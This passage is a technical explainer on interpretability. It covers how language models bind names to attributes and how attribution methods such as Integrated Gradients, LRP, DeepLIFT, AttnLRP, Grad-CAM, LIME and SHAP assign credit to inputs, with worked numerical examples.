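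The same shift appears in released models, but it varies in size. The ratio of symbolic to positional influence rose from 1.82 in Qwen 3 to 2.46 in its vision-language version, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 for Qwen 2.5. These pairs of models may differ in more than their exposure to images, so the small transformer is better evidence for the cause.

Variety in the training data also affects how networks bind names to attributes in text. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to recall which of two attributes went with a name. When any token could be a name or an attribute in training, exchanging the binding IDs switched the answer every time. When each token had only one of these roles in training and the test reversed them, the exchange switched the answer 44% of the time. A network without attention also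 learned binding IDs, and exchanging them switched its answer every time, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

### When pairs change or recall fails

A later sentence can change which attribute goes with which name. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap the contents. The Gemma and Llama models they tested seemed to keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when the question came, rather than as soon as they read the instruction. Asked about Box R, they switched to Box S's tag and retrieved "sock" from where the prompt first mentioned it.

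The number of name-attribute pairs a model can handle varies widely. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured the number of pairs at which recall fell more than halfway from its one-pair level to chance. This number was between 3 and 6 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24.

A model can answer wrongly even when its activations encode the right pairing. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 14 models with eight pairs. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe could still identify the right item in about 32% of cases on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. Pushing the activations towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models, so some of these errors happen during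 retrieval.

A model can also answer correctly when its link between a name and an attribute is weak. In *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model the pairs and a question, and varied the language of each. When both were in English, the model was 99.5% accurate, and the right item's log-probability was 5.45 higher than the wrong one's. When the pairs were in Mandarin and the question was in Arabic, accuracy was still 90%, but the gap fell to 2.80.

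### What the answer "Rome" depends on

Replacing "Rome" with "Oslo" changes the answer to "Oslo", so "Rome" should clearly be credited. Assigning credit for its link to "Bob" is harder. Suppose the tags are single numbers, −1 for the first pair and +1 for the second, and a city's score is twice the product of its tag and Bob's. Rome scores 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and Paris scores 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2.

If we delete "Alice lives in Paris", Bob and Rome become the first pair, so both their tags change to −1, and Rome's score is still 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2. Judged by its effect on this score, the clause gets no credit, even though it determined both tags and changing either tag alone would have lowered the score by 4. The two effects cancel, as they did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of both names and cities.

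A word that changes only one side of the match can reverse the answer, even if it names neither Bob nor a city. Adding "Then they swap homes" before the question changes the right answer to "Paris". If the model handles this as Oh and Demberg describe, "swap" changes the tag used for Bob to −1, so Paris scores 2 and Rome −2. Replacing "swap" with "paint" makes the right answer "Rome" again, so the credit due to each city depends on a verb in another sentence.

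In a long list, pairs that don't involve Bob can also affect the model's answer about him. Suppose Bob is tenth of twenty people, the positional weight is 10, and the bell curve has a width of 3. The positional term then puts Rome only 0.07 ahead of the next person's city, which makes Rome just 7% more likely if nothing else distinguishes them. Deleting the nine pairs before Bob's puts him first, where the width might be 0.5. Rome's lead then grows to 6.9, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely as the next person's city. If the lexical signal is weak, removing sentences about other people could therefore correct a wrong answer.

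Even the word after a name can carry part of the link between the name and its attribute. For questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to "medicine" in the layers where it mattered most, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to the next word as well reduced accuracy to 8%, although blocking that word alone lowered it by only one percentage point. In "where does Bob live?", a test that blocked one word at a time would therefore attribute almost nothing to "live", even if "live" held a second copy of the information about Bob.

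## Attribution by gradients and backward propagation

A *gradient* scores each input feature by the output's rate of change with respect to it. A single *backward pass* computes all these rates by starting at the output and multiplying rates of change layer by layer back to the input. Scoring each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by changing it and rerunning the network would instead take 150,528 extra runs. Training uses the same calculation for the weights, so deep-learning libraries include it.

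For the car formula, the gradient is the list of weights, and *gradient times input* is each weight times its input's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) calls the gradient a *local* attribution, which shows how to change the output, and gradient times input a *global* one, which shows what each input contributed to the output. Multiplying by the input also makes heatmaps of images sharper, although some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

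### Saturation

In a deep network, the gradient describes only what tiny changes to the input would do, and that can be nothing at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This flattening is called *saturation*.

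Saturation can be severe in real networks. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a photograph that the Inception classifier labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times input summed to only 0.000046 over all the pixels, and the highlighted pixels included an irrelevant area below a bridge. When the experimenters dimmed the photograph, the score stayed nearly flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. Below that level, the gradients were large and were strongest on the boat and its spout of water.

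### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline $\tilde{x}$ to the input $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this gradually brightens the photograph. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, so the credit is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

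That agreement is no accident. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})\big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the credits. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, or $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The credits therefore satisfy completeness for any baseline. This also holds for ReLU networks, despite their sharp bends, because the theorem only requires a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere.

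In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. In the example, three equal steps would place these points at 0.67, 1.33 and 2 and give a credit of 2 × ⅓ = 0.67 instead of 1. We can therefore use completeness to check whether there are enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total credit within 5% of the change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

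Sundararajan and colleagues justified Integrated Gradients with *axioms*, properties that any attribution should have. The method meets the three requirements in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's theorem, one of which is completeness. It also has *implementation invariance*, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Integrating gradients along a curved route from the baseline to the input satisfies all these properties too. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that use a single route, only the one that uses the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values.

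The axioms still leave room for judgement. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where the first input is always the smaller, so it gives that input all the credit. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

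The method has uncovered faults in trained networks. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, it credited the word "charles" for the prediction that a question needed a yes or no. In a chemistry network, it gave identical credit to atoms bonded to different neighbours, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to find a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

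### Choosing a baseline and a route

Integrated Gradients multiplies every score by $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) also gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of 0 would be life-threatening, but a baseline of zeros would give it no credit for the model's prediction of high risk.

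Other baselines fix this problem but introduce new ones:

| Baseline | What it improves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel as far as possible from its actual value | No pixel gets zero automatically | The baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred photograph | Removes detail without choosing a colour | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Random noise | No colour is always invisible | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
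| Average over many baselines | Chance matches matter less | Someone has to choose which baselines to average over |

*Expected gradients* takes the last approach, averaging the product of $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ and the gradient over random baselines and random points on the routes from them to the input. In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gives a credit of 1 and a baseline of 1.5 gives a credit of 0, so the average is ½ if the two baselines are equally likely. This requires many more passes through the network, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out.

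An explicit baseline can also help, because it makes clear what comparison the scores describe. But *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a simple chaotic system, warns that a baseline set to the average state of such a system may never occur in it. Even the straight line between two realistic states may cross states with no physical meaning, where the model's gradients may be unrealistic.

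Researchers have therefore tried other paths. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020) starts from a blurred version of the image and sharpens it, which removes the need for a separate baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the difference between the input and the baseline into components and adds the largest first, so that broad structure appears before fine detail. It reports less noisy heatmaps and better test scores than earlier path methods. A cleaner heatmap is easier to read, but it could hide a network's real sensitivity to noise.

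Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2022) point out in *Distilled Gradient Aggregation* that, because of the route, changing one feature can also change another feature's credit, even if the gradient at the input stays the same. For the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½ at (1, 1). Raising $x_1$ to 2 raises the credit for $x_2$ to ⅔, because the unit now turns on a third of the way along the line from the baseline instead of halfway. Jeon and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but it reflects a real interaction, since with a larger $x_1$, a smaller $x_2$ is enough to turn the unit on.

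Path methods also differ in how they divide credit at each step of the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them as ways of dividing each small change in the output among the features. If two features move equally and have gradients of 3 and 1, Integrated Gradients gives them 75% and 25% of the change. A variant that squares the gradients gives them 90% and 10%, which reduces the effect of small, noisy gradients. But squaring also removes minus signs, so a feature that lowered the output can get positive credit.

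### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, works backwards through the network without needing a route. It starts with the output's value, called its *relevance*, and divides it among the units in the previous layer, then does the same for each of those units until all the relevance reaches the input. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the total stays the same at every layer. The basic rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of unit $j$ in proportion to what each earlier unit contributed to it:

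$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j}\, R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant called the *bias*, which absorbs its own share. The *ε-rule* is named after $\varepsilon$, a tiny number in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

Take a network with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, two hidden units and no biases:

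$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2 = 3.$$

The hidden units contribute 6 and −3 to the output, so those are their relevances. The first unit received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so it passes back 4 and 2. The second received 4 and −1, so it passes back −4 and 1.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | −4 | 0 |
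| $x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The input $x_1$ gets no credit because its two effects cancel. This is correct for small changes, since the output equals $3x_2$ while both units are on. But setting $x_1$ to 0 turns the second unit off and lowers the output from 3 to 2. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also miss this drop, since they assign 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$.

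The agreement arises partly because the ε-rule equals gradient times input whenever all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, as Ancona and colleagues proved. The ε-rule therefore also fails on the saturation example, where the bias absorbs the whole output. It can break down with some other functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, which has the value ½ at zero. Because the rule divides a unit's output by its input, an input of 0.01 to a sigmoid unit multiplies the relevance by about 50.

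*DeepLIFT* is a similar method that uses differences from a baseline. It runs the network on the baseline and records every activation. During the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The credit is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as for Integrated Gradients, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

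Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, except in networks that multiply activations together, where it can violate completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both DeepLIFT and LRP can score features differently in two networks with identical behaviour, because rates of change over large steps don't combine from layer to layer as true gradients do.

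### How shared hidden units enter the scores

None of these methods needs to know what the hidden units represent. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient for an input as a sum over every path from that input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its units. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units has a billion such paths from each input to each output. The backward pass computes their sum without listing them. The methods differ in what they use for the slope at each unit, where $z$ is the unit's incoming sum and $\bar{z}$ is that sum for the baseline:

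| Method | Slope at each unit | Result multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP with the ε-rule | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$ | $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $f'(z)$ at each point on the route, with the path sums then averaged | $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ |

Inputs can therefore be scored even when a unit responds to several unrelated things. In the earlier example of a cat sitting on a car, LRP splits the unit's credit of 6, passing 4 back to the cat's pixels and 2 to the car's. The credit for the cat is correct, even though it looks like a mistake, because the cat raised the logit.

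However, the sum doesn't show how the network used each input. The 0 for $x_1$ could mean that the network ignores $x_1$ or, as here, that $x_1$ strongly drives two opposing units. Similarly, a red square and a blue circle might each get credit for an answer, but the attributions wouldn't show whether the network paired each colour with the right shape.

### Attention and normalization

Transformers complicate the backward pass in two places. Most of them normalize the activations before each attention step or MLP, which involves dividing by a measure of their spread. In attention, they multiply the information at each token by an *attention weight* that itself depends on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient times input violates conservation in both places.

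Normalization removes nearly all of the credit. For example, the activations $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1 and −1. Any other pair with the larger number first gives the same result, so the gradient is zero and neither activation gets credit for the output of 1. Ali and colleagues instead treat the standard deviation as a constant. The first output then becomes $(x_1 - x_2)/2$, and the credits are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.

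They also treat attention weights as constants. Credit then goes to the tokens from which attention copied information, but not to whatever caused the model to attend to those tokens. For "where does Bob live?", "Rome" could get credit for supplying the answer, while the "Bob" in the question would get none for directing attention to "Rome". The attribution at that step would omit the link between the name and the city, which the model's binding tags provide.

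Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, tried to keep this second kind of credit. Where attention multiplies a weight by the information at a token, their method gives each factor half the relevance. It passes the weight's half back through the softmax, the function that turns matching scores into attention weights that add up to one:

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

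where $x_i$ is a matching score, $s_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and $R'_i$ is the relevance that reached that weight. A final rule divides the relevance of each matching score equally between the two vectors that attention compared.

The softmax gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues let a bias absorb some of the relevance, sometimes most of it. With scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If all the relevance arrives at the first weight, only 24% of it reaches the first score. With scores of 10 and 0, less than 0.1% does, so saturation is a problem here too.

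Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful scores than earlier methods on LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, using roughly the computation of one backward pass. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP's rules for transformers amount to gradient times input with changes to some of the nonlinear layers, so ordinary software can run them.

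With the even split, the scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't affect the answer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives each number 8 in both cases.

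They also compared the scores with the effect of removing each token from film reviews classified by BERT, an older language model. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for a version that holds attention weights fixed. On long reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated Gradients scored close to zero on both. But removing one token at a time misses information that the model holds in two places. When they removed tokens from short reviews cumulatively, highest-scoring first, AttnLRP's ranking lowered the output further. These results come from a single small model and don't settle which way of handling attention is better.

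Attribution methods can also lose the credit due to a token's position. Some transformers add a vector for each token's position to the vector for the token. If the token contributes 3 to a coordinate of the sum and the position contributes 1, the ε-rule assigns a quarter of that coordinate's relevance to the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier methods discarded this share, and they add rules to keep it. They also cover models such as LLaMA 3, which apply position inside attention. They report considerably better results than AttnLRP on text and images. However, their final score for each token counts only positive contributions, so it leaves out evidence against the output.

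So far, each program has needed a separate rule for passing relevance backward through each new type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead works from the list of basic operations that deep-learning software records during a run. It passes relevance back through an operation only after all of that operation's relevance has arrived, because many later operations may use the same activation.

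### Grad-CAM

For locating evidence in an image, a standard choice is *Grad-CAM*, which stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, in which each *channel* applies the same weights at every position and so produces a grid of activations showing where a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the chosen logit $y$ over all $Z$ positions in each channel, then uses these averages as weights to add up the channels:

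$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $M$ is the heatmap. Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 at the top left and an average gradient of 0.5, while another has an activation of 4 at the bottom right and an average gradient of −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so only the top left is highlighted in the heatmap.

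The map is coarse because the layer it comes from has few cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the map to fit the photograph makes the map look smooth but adds no detail. The map might show that a Pomeranian's face mattered, but it couldn't separate the left eye from the right. Each cell also depends on pixels well outside its own square.

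Earlier layers have finer grids, but averaging the gradient over positions loses more information there if a channel raises the logit in some places and lowers it in others. Such channels seem to be common. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that early channels in ResNet-50 with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and that this link weakened in later layers.

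Grad-CAM sums hundreds or thousands of channels into one heatmap, so the heatmap doesn't show which channels produced a bright area. Two properties in the same place look the same as one, and the scores don't add up to the logit.

### Contributions of hidden units

A backward pass also produces a score for every hidden unit on its way to the input. Unlike a ReLU unit's activation, this score can be negative, which means the unit lowered the output.

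Melander and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the hidden layers of ResNet-50 to compute each channel's contribution to the output for 50,000 images. They used only 10 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. In every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. These groups matched image categories better than groups based on activations did, particularly in the middle layers. Removing 2% of the channels, all from the two groups most closely related to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and left other categories largely unaffected.

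Achtibat and colleagues also used relevance scores in a language model, to find units that mattered when it completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They could change the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by turning off a unit related to cold and activating others.

Scores for hidden units can also speed up activation patching. Instead of running the network once per patch, *attribution patching* estimates each patch's effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Saturation can make this estimate wrong too. If the $x$ in the first example were a hidden activation, replacing its value of 2 with 0 would lower the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 predicts no change. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from LRP because gradients are noisy in large models. This substitution fits Arora and colleagues' finding that MLP units did as well as autoencoder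 features once the attribution method held the nonlinear parts fixed.

Unlike scores for inputs, scores for hidden units depend on the basis chosen for the hidden layer. In the triangle that stores three features in two hidden units, suppose only feature 2 is active, with value 1. Activation times gradient assigns ¼ and ¾ of the credit for feature 2's output to the two hidden units. Rotating the hidden layer and the next weights together leaves the output unchanged, but if the rotation aligns feature 2 with one unit, that unit gets all the credit. The input's credit is 1 in both cases.

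## Attribution by removing or replacing parts of the input

Removal methods change part of the input, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. They don't need gradients, so they also work on commercial models that return only answers and their probabilities. The simplest is *occlusion*, which Zeiler and Fergus carried out with their grey square to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. The score for feature $i$ is

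$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with a baseline value in place of feature $i$.

The size of the square affects the result. Ancona and colleagues found that the heatmap for a photograph focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Redundancy is a likely reason. If the classifier needs only one of a dog's eyes, the score drops only when the square covers both. But a very large square can't separate the effects of neighbouring parts. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes in an appendix, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and favours 35 by 35. Moving a square of that size across a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one pixel at a time, takes 190 × 190 = 36,100 runs of the network.

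### LIME: a linear model fitted to masked copies

*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides many regions at once and fits a linear model to the results. For a photograph, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions. It then makes copies with random sets of regions greyed out and runs the network on each copy. A list $z$ describes each copy, with 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. Finally, LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

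$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies that hide less of the input count more, and $\sigma$ controls how much more. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution for region $i$. LIME keeps only a fixed number of regions, such as ten, so a person can understand the result.

Changing $\sigma$ can change the regions' weights. Suppose the output is 1 when two regions are both visible and 0 otherwise. If all four possible copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each region a weight of ½. If $\sigma$ is very small, the copy with both regions hidden hardly counts, and each region gets a weight close to 1, which is the value occlusion gives.

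Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The method can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it hides. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single region is responsible, and greying out regions won't reveal the cause. A linear model may fit badly even close to the original input, although its error on the masked copies is some indication of this.

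### Learned masks

Instead of trying random masks, a program can search for the smallest region that preserves the output. Sarpong and Commey write a partly masked input as $z \odot x + (1-z) \odot \tilde{x}$, where each entry of $z$ lies between 0 and 1 and blends a feature with its baseline value. A *learned mask* is the result of adjusting $z$ by gradient descent to make

$$f\big(z \odot x + (1-z) \odot \tilde{x}\big) - \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

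as large as possible. The first term rewards a high output, and the second charges for every feature that stays visible, at a rate $\lambda$.

A small region that preserves the output may leave out other parts of the input that also support it. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, the "dog" logit is 5 if either is visible, and a mask's score is the logit minus 1 for each dog it keeps visible. Keeping one dog scores 5 − 1 = 4 and keeping both scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the best mask hides one dog. Which dog it hides may depend on where the search started. If the mask can vary freely at every pixel, the search may also produce a scattered pattern that raises the logit without looking like a dog, so designers usually force masks to be smooth.

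### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion removes a feature while all the others are present, but the feature may matter more or less when some of them are missing. The *Shapley value* averages over these cases. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average change over all orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

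where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a dog's snout and at least one ear are visible, and 0 otherwise. There are six orders in which to add these three parts. Adding the snout raises the output to 1 in four of them, and adding each ear does so in one, so the snout gets ⅔ and each ear gets ⅙. Occluding one part at a time gives the snout 1 and each ear 0, because the output stays at 1 when only one ear is hidden.

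In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies completeness, gives interchangeable features equal credit, gives a feature that never matters no credit, and adds up credits when outputs are added. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, splits $v$ into conjunctions, each of which is 1 only if all its features are present. With $a$ for the snout and $b$ and $c$ for the ears, the classifier's output is

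$$v = ab + ac - abc.$$

The features in a conjunction are interchangeable, so they must share its credit equally. The snout therefore gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and each ear gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features. A photograph divided into a 7-by-7 grid has about 560 trillion sets, which would take nearly 18,000 years to evaluate at a thousand runs per second.

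*SHAP*, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Its most general version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but gives a copy with $|z|$ visible features the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

With ten features, a copy with one visible feature has a weight of 0.1, 70 times the weight of a copy with five. The fit must also be exact for the full input and for the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all possible copies gives exactly the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP approximates them by fitting a sample. One can also estimate the values by sampling random orders of the features, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly without sampling.

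### What it means to remove a feature

The formula takes $v(S)$ for granted, but a network needs a number in every input position, so something has to replace a missing feature. Besides a fixed baseline, Sarpong and Commey describe two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The *interventional* value function fills in the missing features $\bar S$ with values from a reference dataset, regardless of the values of the remaining features. The *conditional* value function averages only over cases that match those remaining values. The two agree whenever the features are independent, which real features rarely are.

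Suppose a lender's model gives applicants a score of 10 if they have a high income and 0 if they don't, regardless of whether they own a home. Half of all applicants have a high income, half own a home, and 90% have both or neither. For an applicant with both, the credits for income and home ownership must add up to 5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of 5.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
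|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither feature known | 5 | 5 |
| $v$ with only income known | 10 | 10 |
| $v$ with only home ownership known | 5 | 9 |
| $v$ with both known | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of income | 5 | 3 |
| Shapley value of home ownership | 0 | 2 |

In the conditional column, income adds 5 if it comes first but only 1 if it comes second, so its average is 3. Home ownership gets 2, even though the model never uses it, because it predicts income. This score would mislead someone checking whether the model uses home ownership.

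The interventional version has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on combinations that may never occur. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the model computes

$$f = 10x_1 + 100x_1(1-x_2).$$

The second term is zero for every real input, so the output is always 0 or 10. At the input (1, 1), the interventional Shapley values are 30 and −25, while the conditional ones are 2.5 each. The interventional values accurately describe the function, but they depend on its output for an input that never occurs.

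Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one can use impossible inputs like the one above. KernelSHAP uses the interventional version by default and TreeSHAP supports both, so two sets of "SHAP values" for the same prediction can differ without either being a mistake.

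### Red, square and red square

Even when the value function has been chosen, one score per feature doesn't show whether the features interacted. Let $r$ be 1 if something in a picture is red and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if something is square and 0 otherwise. The product $rs$ is 0 unless both are present, while the average $(r+s)/2$ increases by 1/2 for each one present.

| | $rs$ | $(r+s)/2$ |
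|---|---|---|
| Output with red only | 0 | ½ |
| Output with square only | 0 | ½ |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of $r$ and $s$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated Gradients for $r$ and $s$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |

The baseline is 0 for both features, where both functions output 0. For the product, red adds nothing if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, which averages to ½. For the average, it adds ½ either way. Integrated Gradients agrees because the product's gradient with respect to $r$ is $s$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 on the way from the baseline. The last row is

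$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

the part of the output that neither feature produces alone.

The scores of ½ and ½ don't determine whether red alone would produce an output of 0 or ½. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so the product's joint effect has to be included in the separate scores for red and square. Occlusion doesn't have to satisfy completeness, and it distinguishes the two functions by giving each feature a score of 1 for the product and ½ for the average. With many features, though, high occlusion scores wouldn't identify which features interact with each other.

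Sometimes the separate scores are all zero. In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) describe a network that outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), all the other methods they compared gave both inputs a score of zero, although changing either input alone would lower the output from 1 to 0. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Their own method keeps positive and negative effects separate and gives each input both +1 and −1. They argue that such conflicts matter in medicine, where a normal temperature might be reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

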